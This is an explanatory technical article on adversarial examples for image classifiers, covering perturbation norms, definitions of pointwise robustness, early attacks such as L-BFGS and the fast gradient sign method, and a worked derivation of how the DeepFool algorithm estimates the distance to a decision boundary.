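# DeepFool and the measurement of adversarial robustness: pointwise robustness, adversarial frequency and adversarial severity

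## Classifiers, decision boundaries and small perturbations

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it a different label. The change can be too faint for a person to see. Researchers judge how vulnerable a classifier is by measuring how far an input has to move before its label changes. The shortest such distance is the classifier's pointwise robustness at that input. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presents a fast algorithm for estimating it. Two statistics, adversarial frequency and adversarial severity, summarise these distances over many inputs.

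Such measurements have often overstated robustness, because weak attacks miss small perturbations that would fool the classifier. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the field has a history of defences that their makers tested against weak attacks and that stronger attacks later broke.

### Scores, labels and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for a colour one. Call the list $x$ and its length $n$. The classifier $f$ computes from $x$ one number per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. These are the scores, or logits, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score:

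$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

The last step is usually a function called softmax, which rescales the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, so people can treat them as probabilities (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. For example, a toy classifier with two input numbers and two classes, A and B, might have the scores $f_A = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $f_B = x_1 + 2x_2$. At $x = (0.5, 0.6)$ the scores are 2.1 and 1.7, so the label is A. The difference $f_A - f_B$ is $2x_1 - x_2$, which equals 0.4 at this input, and the boundary is the line where the difference is zero.

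The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list of $n$ slopes, one for each entry of $x$. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that entry increases. In the toy case the gradient of the lead is $(2, -1)$ everywhere, so lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 cuts the lead by 0.2, and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 cuts it by another 0.1. In a real network the slopes vary with the input, and software computes them by back-propagation, which *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes as the chain rule applied backwards through the layers. Training uses back-propagation to adjust the network's weights, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and continues the same calculation back to the pixels.

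Most results in this literature come from three image datasets. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 784 grey pixels. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The most used part of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Because it is so large, most researchers test attacks on only a portion of it (Yuan, He and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

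### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation $r$ is the list of changes that turns $x$ into $x + r$. To call it small, one needs a norm, a rule that gives the whole list a single size. For $p \geq 1$ the general formula is

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and four cases matter here. The table works them out for $r = (0.03, -0.04, 0, 0)$ and for two changes to a CIFAR-10 image whose values run from 0 to 1.

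| Norm | What it measures | $r$ | All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.05 | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 0.031 | 1 |

The last two columns rank in opposite orders under ℓ∞ and ℓ0. The faint change to the whole image is about thirty times smaller than the change to a single value under ℓ∞, but three thousand times larger under ℓ0. Interpreting a distance therefore requires knowing which norm was used, and a classifier that withstands faint changes everywhere may still be fooled by a few large ones. None of the norms closely matches human vision. Carlini and Wagner use ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because earlier work did, and they decline to say which is best. They count ℓ0 in pixels, so a change to all three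 colours of one pixel counts once.

Pixel scales also cause confusion. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A threshold ε, the largest perturbation size that an evaluation counts, may appear on either scale. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gives ε = 8/255 as its example of a standard ℓ∞ threshold, which is about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale and 8 grey levels on the older 0-to-255 scale. On both scales, attacks clip any value that would fall outside the range so that the perturbed image remains valid.

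### Why ReLU networks are linear in pieces

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and passes every result through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(0, z)$, leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero.

For any input, some of these units are on (positive) and the others are off. If the input changes so little that no unit switches, the units that are on pass their values through unchanged and the units that are off output zero. The network then only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Inputs that share the same on-off pattern form a region, and the network has one such formula in each region.

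Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes two numbers $(u, v)$ and has two layers of three ReLUs. At $(1, 2)$ the first layer computes $u$, $v$ and $-v$, and the ReLUs turn these into 1, 2 and 0. The second layer subtracts the first and third of these values from the second to get 1, and copies the second and third, 2 and 0. The output is the first result minus the second plus the third, or −1. Wherever $u > 0$ and $v > u$, the same four units are on and the output is exactly $-u$. At $(1, -2)$ a different set of units is on, and the output is $-v$, or 2. The network has seven such regions, each with a different set of units on.

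Within a region, the difference between two scores is a linear function, so any decision boundary that crosses the region is flat there, and the gradient predicts the scores exactly. Outside the region, the prediction is only an approximation. Mapping all the regions in advance is also difficult. Stargalla and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, even counting them is intractable for networks with a single hidden layer.

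### The first two attacks

People had fooled simpler classifiers before anyone tried it on deep networks. NIST's history has two groups, Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek, defeating linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), showed that deep image classifiers had the same weakness and gave adversarial examples their name. They picked a wrong label $l$ and asked for the closest image that the network would label that way:

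$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

Solving this directly is hard, because a label gives no hint of progress until it flips. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The loss is a smooth function that falls as the network gives label $l$ a higher probability, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily a large perturbation is penalised. For each value of $c$, Szegedy and colleagues ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, and an outer search adjusted $c$. If $c$ is too high, the perturbation is too small to change the label; if it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for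 the minimum $c$ that works, which seems to be a mistake, since a higher $c$ gives a smaller perturbation. Carlini and Wagner restate the aim as finding the $c$ that gives the closest adversarial example. The method would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so it finds an approximation.

The attack worked on every network and image tested. For one small MNIST network with a test error of 1.64%, the average distortion needed was 0.058, as a root mean square over the 784 pixels, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. Random noise was far less effective on that network. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced no errors, and noise of 0.3, five times the adversarial distortion, produced an error rate of 5%. The direction of a perturbation evidently matters much more than its size, so testing a classifier with random noise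 is a poor way to measure how close its nearest decision boundary is.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this sensitivity to linearity. Suppose a score is linear, $w^\top x$, and each pixel value may change by at most ε. The most damaging change moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight and $n$ is the number of values. The shift therefore grows with $n$, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. With 3,072 values, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 9.6. Earlier explanations attributed the sensitivity to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues' own results fit that view poorly, since a linear classifier on MNIST needed a distortion of 0.062, almost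 the same as the network above.

If networks are close to linear (and designers choose ReLUs partly because near-linear networks are easier to train), one gradient should be enough to attack them. The fast gradient sign method computes

$$r = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the training loss for the correct label $y$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. There is no search and no target label. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST the method drove the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a more capable network to 89.4%. A quarter of the whole pixel range is a lot, roughly 64 grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the ground that MNIST images are practically black and white, so that people can still read the digits.

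Their best-known figure shows an ImageNet photograph perturbed with ε = 0.007. They equate this value with the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixels. On a 0-to-1 scale that step is 0.0039, so early ε values are not always comparable with modern ones. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still uses the method, with clipping to the range from 0 to 1, alongside two variants that step along the gradient itself rather than its sign.

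### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

Szegedy and colleagues' method searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which makes it a minimum-norm attack. In the fast gradient sign method, the experimenter chooses a maximum size ε, and the attack tries to do as much damage as possible within that limit. This is a fixed-budget attack, which looks for any label-changing perturbation of size at most ε. Cinà and colleagues sort gradient-based attacks into these two families, and the division is about as old as the attacks. Biggio and colleagues, who discovered gradient-based attacks independently in 2013, aimed for the most confident error rather than the smallest perturbation, according to NIST.

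The toy classifier shows the difference. From $(0.5, 0.6)$, the fast gradient sign method lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by ε each, which cuts A's lead of 0.4 by 3ε. At ε = 0.1 the lead is still 0.1 and the attack fails. At ε = 0.15 class B is ahead by 0.05 and the attack succeeds, with a perturbation larger than necessary. A minimum-norm attack in the ℓ∞ norm would return 0.4/3, or about 0.133, the point at which the scores tie. (Strictly, the label flips just beyond it.)

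One could get the same figure by rerunning the sign method with smaller and smaller ε, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes such a search. The search is exact on a two-class linear classifier. On a deep network, it finds the shortest successful step in only one direction, and a step in another direction may be shorter. Minimum-norm attacks on deep networks can also miss the shortest step, so the distance they return is an upper bound on the true one, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

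Attacks also differ in whether they aim at a particular label. Szegedy and colleagues' attack is targeted, because the experimenter chooses the target label $l$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any change of label, so it is the version relevant to the distance to the decision boundary. A targeted attack can be made untargeted by trying every other label and keeping the result closest to the original image, which on ImageNet takes 999 searches per image.

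The main argument for the sign method was speed, since it needs one gradient per image, while the L-BFGS attack needs a long optimisation for every value of $c$. Carlini and Wagner describe the sign method as designed to be "fast, rather than optimal". When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, they objected that the L-BFGS search was too slow for large datasets and that the single sign step only coarsely approximated the smallest perturbation.

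## Pointwise robustness: the distance to the nearest change of label

A minimum-norm attack returns a distance, and judging that distance requires a definition of the true one. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, gave the definition that goes with the name pointwise robustness. They begin with a yes-or-no property. A classifier $f$ is $(x, \varepsilon)$-robust if every input $x'$ within ℓ∞ distance ε of $x$ gets the same label as $x$:

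$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

The pointwise robustness is the value of ε at which this property starts to fail:

$$\rho(f, x) = \inf\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : f \text{ is not } (x, \varepsilon)\text{-robust}\}.$$

A larger neighbourhood contains every smaller one, so if the property fails at one ε, it fails at every larger ε. A perturbation of size ε or less can therefore change the label if ε is above ρ, but not if ε is below it.

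DeepFool's inventors had written down the same idea a few months earlier, in the ℓ2 norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call

$$\Delta(x; \hat{k}) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) \ne \hat{k}(x)$$

the robustness of the classifier at $x$. Neither definition names a target label. One can also define a separate distance to each other label, and ρ is then the smallest of them.

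### Why the definition uses an infimum

The toy classifier from the previous section predicts A where $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive and B where it is negative. From $(0.5, 0.6)$, lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ by 0.4/3 each produces an exact tie. Suppose that ties go to A. Then a step of 0.4/3 keeps label A, but any larger step, such as 0.134 or 0.1334, gives label B. For every step that changes the label, a smaller one also does, so there is no minimum. The infimum still exists and equals 0.4/3, the largest number that no label-changing step falls below.

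If ties count as a change of label, the minimum exists and equals the same number. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) counts them this way by including the boundary in the region to be reached. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also write a minimum, but their formula for a linear classifier gives a point exactly on the boundary, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. DeepFool can therefore overestimate the distance by 2% even when the direction is perfect.

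For a classifier that gives every input the same label, the set in the definition is empty and ρ is infinite.

### The formula for linear classifiers

When the label depends only on the sign of a linear score $w^\top x + b$, the distance to the boundary has a closed form:

$$\rho_p(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, by which $|w^\top r| \le \|w\|_q \|r\|_p$ for every $r$. A perturbation $r$ reaches the boundary only if $w^\top r$ cancels the score, so $\|r\|_p$ can't be smaller than the fraction above. Some perturbation attains that value, so the bound is exact.

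For the toy classifier, $w = (2, -1)$ and the score at $(0.5, 0.6)$ is 0.4.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of $w$ | Distance | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0) |
| ℓ2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0.179 | (−0.16, 0.08) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 | 0.133 | (−0.133, 0.133) |

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the distance as the radius at which a ball growing around $x$ first touches the boundary. In $\ell_2$ the ball is round, and the shortest path meets the boundary at right angles. In $\ell_\infty$ the ball is a cube that touches the boundary at a corner, so every entry of $x$ moves by the same amount.

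The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, which are close together with two inputs, can be far apart with many. For a classifier with $n$ inputs, the ℓ2 distance is between the ℓ∞ distance and $\sqrt{n}$ times the ℓ∞ distance. On CIFAR-10 $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55, so nobody can convert a published ℓ2 distance into an ℓ∞ distance without knowing more about the classifier.

With several classes, one applies the formula to the predicted class and each rival in turn and keeps the smallest result:

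$$\rho_p(x) = \min_{k \ne \hat{k}} \frac{f_{\hat{k}}(x) - f_k(x)}{\|w_{\hat{k}} - w_k\|_q}.$$

The class with the nearest decision boundary need not be the one with the second-highest score. If we add a third class, C, with the score $-2x_1 + 4x_2$ to the toy classifier, then at $(0.5, 0.6)$ A scores 2.1, B scores 1.7 and C scores 1.4. But A's lead over C has the gradient $(5, -3)$, so it can shrink much faster with distance than A's lead over B. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary with C is $0.7/\sqrt{34}$, or 0.120, against 0.179 for B.

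A ReLU network is linear only within a region around $x$. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the formula, applied with that region's weights, gives the exact distance if the result is no larger than the distance to the region's edge. Otherwise, the nearest decision boundary may lie in another region with different weights, and finding ρ requires a search.

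### Prediction or truth

Both Bastani's and DeepFool's definitions compare the new label with the classifier's own prediction for $x$, not with the correct answer. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) points out that the distance can therefore be estimated on unlabelled data. It also means that an "adversarial" perturbation can correct a mistake. If $(0.5, 0.6)$ really belongs to class B, the two-class toy classifier misclassifies it, yet ρ is still 0.133 in ℓ∞, and the perturbation changes the label to the correct one. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) explicitly allows for this case, where the original prediction is wrong and the new one is right.

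*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same infimum, in ℓ2, but sets the distance to zero for a misclassified input. This can affect a large share of a dataset. CaffeNet, one of the ImageNet networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, had an error rate of 42.6%. *MACER*'s definition gives distance zero to all the images it misclassified, which have positive distances under Moosavi-Dezfooli's.

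Researchers who try to prove that no perturbation within ε changes a label still use both conventions. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares the new label with the network's own output, while *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) requires correct predictions to stay unchanged.

There is a third option. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what the label of the perturbed input $x'$ has to differ from:

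- the classifier's prediction for $x$ ("prediction change");
- the true label of $x$ ("corrupted instance"), which gives Zhai's zero for misclassified inputs;
- the true label of $x'$ itself ("error region").

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about $x$ and the perturbation is too small to change what the input really is. Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region definition because only it guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. A classifier that is right about every possible input has no error region, but its prediction-change distance is still finite, because the true label changes somewhere. But according to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), the error region usually can't be measured, because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs.

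Assuming that the true label stays the same seems safe for faint changes to photographs, but less safe for MNIST, where the distances are larger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarged DeepFool's perturbations by factors of up to three and concluded that such changes can alter the digit itself, for example from a 1 to a 7.

### Valid images and whole grey levels

DeepFool's definition allows any $x + r$, even one with pixel values below 0 or above 1, which no image file can contain. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) adds a constraint set, for example that every value must lie between 0 and 1. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, limit their input space to the same range.

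The constraint can only increase the distance. At $(0.6, 1)$ the toy classifier's score is 0.2, and the formula gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.067, but that perturbation would raise $x_2$ to 1.067. If $x_2$ cannot exceed 1, only lowering $x_1$ helps, and the distance becomes 0.1, which is 50% larger. For linear classifiers the constrained problem is still convex and easy to solve, though the dual-norm formula no longer solves it. The effect is probably strongest on MNIST, where most pixels are already at one end of the range.

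The constraint is essential in ℓ0. Without it, a large enough change to a single input number flips any two-class linear classifier with a nonzero weight on that number, so the distance is always 1. One also has to say whether the distance counts pixels or input numbers. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verification method for ℓ0, uses budgets of 3 to 6 pixels, and on CIFAR-10 a budget of 3 pixels covers 9 input numbers.

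Rounding causes a further discrepancy, because the definition of ρ lets pixel values vary continuously while an 8-bit file stores whole grey levels. Rounding can move an input that is just across the boundary back to its original side, and Bastani and colleagues found that this happened often on MNIST. They therefore required the new label's score to exceed every other score by a margin. They set the margin at 3.0 for their own method but at 0.15 for their baseline, the L-BFGS attack, because it found far fewer adversarial examples with a larger margin. With the margin at 0.15, 8.3% of the L-BFGS adversarial examples on the MNIST training set still stopped being adversarial after rounding.

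Rounding can move a pixel by up to half a grey level, which is not always negligible. In one of Bastani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, an ℓ∞ change of 3 levels changes the label from "automobile" to "truck". If we allow only whole levels from the start, there are finitely many possible images, so a minimum distance exists whenever any of them has a different label. In ℓ∞, this minimum is a whole number of levels and is never less than ρ.

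*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) states the robustness property for a theoretical network with real-valued parameters. A deployed network computes with finite precision, so very near a boundary it may assign a different label than the theoretical network would.

### Other names for the distance

The literature has no settled name for ρ. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion, and *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses "distance to the decision boundary". Wu and colleagues call it the maximum safe radius, which is the same quantity because the largest ball without a label change ends where the nearest label change begins. "Robustness radius" and "robust radius" are also common.

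| Name | Source | Norm | Particular choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise robustness, ρ | Bastani and colleagues | ℓ∞ | infimum; compared with the prediction |
| Robustness at a point, Δ | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | ℓ2 | minimum; compared with the prediction |
| Minimum adversarial distortion | Weng and colleagues | any ℓp with p ≥ 1 | compared with the prediction |
| Maximum safe radius | Wu and colleagues | mainly ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | values from 0 to 1; one target class at a time; search limited to a distance d |
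| Robust radius | Zhai and colleagues | ℓ2 | zero if misclassified |

Wu and colleagues search for adversarial examples only within a distance $d$. If none exists within that distance, they record a value just above $d$, which means only that the true distance is larger than $d$.

### The distance and its estimates

For a deep network, ρ is usually unknown, and the distance at which an attack succeeds is only an upper bound on it. Bastani and colleagues write $\hat\rho$ for the value their algorithm computes, where $\hat\rho \ge \rho$. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that a security guarantee requires a lower bound, a distance within which the label cannot change. Establishing one takes a proof that covers every input within that distance. If an attack succeeds at 0.20 and a proof rules out any label change up to 0.12, ρ lies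 between 0.12 and 0.20.

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, describe pointwise robustness as an upper bound on the exact robustness radius, and even require it to be strictly larger. But the formula they print is Bastani's infimum, which is the exact radius. They probably confused the quantity with the method for estimating it, since Bastani and colleagues' paper both defines ρ and gives an algorithm that overestimates it. Weng and colleagues, discussing the same algorithm, correctly use "upper bound" for the distortion the algorithm finds.

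The survey also states, wrongly, that every perturbation at least as large as this upper bound changes the label. In the toy classifier, raising $x_1$ by 0.3 moves the input $(0.5, 0.6)$ deeper into class A, even though 0.3 is larger than any of the distances in the table for that input. There are also many counterexamples in real networks. If a network labels two quite different photographs "frog", the difference between them is a perturbation, normally far larger than ρ, and adding it to one photograph produces the other, which is still labelled "frog". In Szegedy and colleagues' noise experiment, too, even large random noise rarely changed a label.

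What does hold is that every neighbourhood larger than ρ contains at least one label-changing perturbation, which an attack still has to find.

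## How DeepFool finds a small perturbation

DeepFool looks for a small perturbation by treating the classifier as linear near the current input. It computes the shortest step to the boundary of that linear classifier, moves there, and repeats from the new point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the method first for two classes and then for any number.

### Two classes

With two classes, a single function $f$ is enough. The label is the sign of $f(x)$ and the decision boundary is the set where $f(x) = 0$, as with the toy classifier's lead $f_A - f_B$. Near the current point $x_i$, DeepFool replaces $f$ with its linear approximation:

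$$f(x_i + r) \approx f(x_i) + \nabla f(x_i)^\top r.$$

Write $g_i$ for the gradient at $x_i$. The shortest $r$, in ℓ2, that makes the right-hand side zero is

$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|g_i\|_2^2}\, g_i.$$

Its length is $|f(x_i)| / \|g_i\|_2$, which is the distance formula for a linear classifier with the local gradient in place of the weights. The whole algorithm is short:

1. Set $x_0 = x$.
2. Compute $f(x_i)$ and its gradient, and move to $x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$.
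3. If the sign of $f$ is still the original one, go back to step 2.
4. Add up the steps and multiply the total by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$.

DeepFool does not require the experimenter to choose a budget ε or a penalty constant, and it computes one gradient per round. On a linear classifier, the first step gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

A curved boundary shows what can go wrong. Take

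$$f(x) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 4,$$

which is zero on an ellipse that extends 2 units from the origin along the first axis and 1 unit along the second. Inside the ellipse $f$ is negative, and outside it is positive. At $(1, 0.5)$ the value is −2 and the gradient is $(2, 4)$, whose squared length is 20. The step is therefore $\tfrac{2}{20}(2, 4) = (0.2, 0.4)$, with length 0.447. It leads to $(1.2, 0.9)$, where $f = 0.68$. The sign has changed, so DeepFool stops after one step. But the nearest point of the ellipse is $(1.111, 0.832)$, only 0.350 away. DeepFool's distance is 28% too long, and the final factor of 1.02 brings the excess to 30%.

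The linear approximation leaves out the curvature of $f$. For this function the error after a step $r$ is exactly $r_1^2 + 4r_2^2$, which is $0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68$ here. Because the error is always positive, every step lands outside the ellipse, whether it starts inside or outside. The table shows DeepFool's steps from $(2, 1)$, a point outside the ellipse.

| Step | Point | $f$ | Length of the next step |
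|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.447 |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.68 | 0.113 |
| 2 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.0375 | 0.0070 |
| 3 | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.000135 | 0.00003 |

In exact arithmetic the loop would never end, with steps shrinking towards zero. Applying the factor of 1.02 after the third step prevents this by bringing $f$ to −0.058, which flips the label. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used package of attacks, lists two safeguards for its version of DeepFool, a termination criterion "to prevent vanishing updates" and a maximum number of iterations.

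### Newton's method and the missing guarantee

In one dimension, Newton's method solves $f(x) = 0$ by following the tangent line to the point where it equals zero, which gives the update $x - f(x)/f'(x)$. DeepFool does the same for one equation with $n$ unknowns. The linear approximation is then zero on a hyperplane instead of at a single point, and DeepFool moves to the nearest point on that hyperplane. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this procedure was already known in numerical analysis as the normal flow method. They also describe it as gradient descent with an adaptive step size.

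The connection to Newton's method explains DeepFool's speed. In *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, Polyak and Tremba (2017) study equations with more unknowns than conditions. They assume that around the starting point $x_0$ the gradient of $f$ is never shorter than $\mu$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. They prove that if $|f(x_0)|$ is below $2\mu^2/L$, and the region where these bounds hold is large enough, the full Newton steps converge quadratically to a solution. This means that once $f$ is small, each new value is roughly proportional to the square of the last. The third column of the table shows this pattern.

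Convergence to the boundary is a weaker property than convergence to its nearest point, however. Polyak and Tremba state that they can't guarantee that the solution is the one closest to the start. Among the topics for future research they list an algorithm for finding the closest one, which for a classifier is the problem of computing pointwise robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, prove a similar convergence result for DeepFool itself and add that it doesn't make the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary, as the shortest one must be. (Their condition requires the distance to the boundary to be less than $(\zeta/\beta)^2$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest gradient length and $\beta$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. But $\zeta/\beta$ is itself a distance, so the printed condition depends on the pixel scale although DeepFool's steps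 do not. The square is probably a slip.)

In the run from $(2, 1)$, DeepFool approaches $(1.727, 0.504)$, which is 0.566 from the start, while the nearest boundary point, $(1.665, 0.554)$, is 0.558 away. Each step is the shortest one from the current point to the boundary according to the local approximation, but the sum of the steps may not be the shortest route from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore call the algorithm greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though they believe its results are good approximations.

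An error of 1.5% is harmless, but errors can be far larger where the gradient is small. At $(0.1, 0)$, near the centre of the ellipse, $f$ is −3.99 and the gradient is $(0.2, 0)$. DeepFool takes a step of 19.95 along the first axis, although the boundary is 0.998 away, almost straight up. To avoid oversized steps, Polyak and Tremba shorten the step wherever $\|\nabla f\|_2^2$ is less than $L|f|$. With $L = 8$ for this function, the first step from $(0.1, 0)$ would be 0.025 instead of 19.95. Shortening the steps doesn't change their direction, though. The gradient has no component along the second axis anywhere on this path, so the shortened steps still end at $(2, 0)$, at a distance of 1.9.

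When a DeepFool step on a ReLU network leaves the linear region where it started, the network's slopes change. The step may already have moved the input into another class. If it hasn't, DeepFool computes another step using the slopes at the new point.

Some researchers explicitly use the DeepFool distance as an upper bound on ρ. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the average DeepFool distance while they trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The average jumped after the first pass through the training data and then fell, even while test accuracy was still improving. When DeepFool failed to find a small perturbation, they added Gaussian noise to the image and tried again until an attack succeeded. Their curves show the upper bound during training, and the true distance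 may not have changed in exactly the same way.

### Many classes

With more than two classes, every rival of the original label $\hat{k}$ has its own boundary with it. At $x_i$, DeepFool computes for each rival $k$ the score gap and the difference of the gradients,

$$f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_{\hat{k}}(x_i), \qquad w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{k}}(x_i),$$

and picks the rival with the nearest linearised boundary:

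$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \ne \hat{k}} \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_2}, \qquad r_i = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_2^2}\, w'_{\hat{l}}.$$

It then moves by $r_i$ and repeats until the label differs from the original one.

DeepFool must divide each score gap by the norm of the gradient difference because the runner-up does not always have the nearest boundary, as the three-class toy classifier showed. Suppose the runner-up trails by 1 and its gradient difference has norm 1, so its linearised boundary is at distance 1. If another class trails by 2 but has a gradient difference of norm 4, its linearised boundary is only 0.5 away, and DeepFool steps towards that class.

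From the point $(0.5, 0.6)$ on the toy classifier, DeepFool moves toward class C. The gap between the scores of A and C is 0.7 and $w'_C = (-5, 3)$, so the step is $\tfrac{0.7}{34}(-5, 3)$, or about $(-0.103, 0.062)$. After this step, A and C tie at 1.853, and B scores 1.721. Multiplying the step by 1.02 gives a perturbation of about $(-0.105, 0.063)$, which changes the prediction to C, with a score of 1.862 against 1.848 for A.

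The inputs that a linear classifier labels $\hat{k}$ form a polyhedron, with one flat face for each rival class whose region borders it. A network's region has curved sides, so DeepFool builds a new approximating polyhedron at every step and moves to its nearest face, which may belong to a different rival each time. It stops as soon as the label changes to any other class, so the final label may not be the one it was heading for. The CleverHans technical report points out that an attacker therefore can't use the method to choose the new label. Mickisch and colleagues mention a simplified variant, by Jiang and colleagues, that targets a particular class and takes only one step.

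Computing all the $w'_k$ takes one gradient per class, or ten per round on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. CleverHans saves time by considering only a fixed number of top-scoring classes. This can miss a class with a low score but a steep gradient difference, like C in the toy example, and the perturbation is then longer than the full algorithm's. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues count an average of 23 gradient computations per image for DeepFool on an ImageNet network, so they probably used a shortlist too.

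DeepFool's step length also depends on whether $f_k$ stands for scores or for the softmax probabilities computed from them. Both give the same decision boundary, but the probabilities have a small gradient when the network is confident, which makes the step longer. On a two-class linear classifier with weight vector $w$ and a score lead of $z$, DeepFool returns the exact distance $z/\|w\|_2$ when applied to the scores, but its first step has length $\sinh(z)/\|w\|_2$ when applied to the probabilities. For a lead of 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence, this step is about 15 times too long, and the attack stops there because the label has changed.

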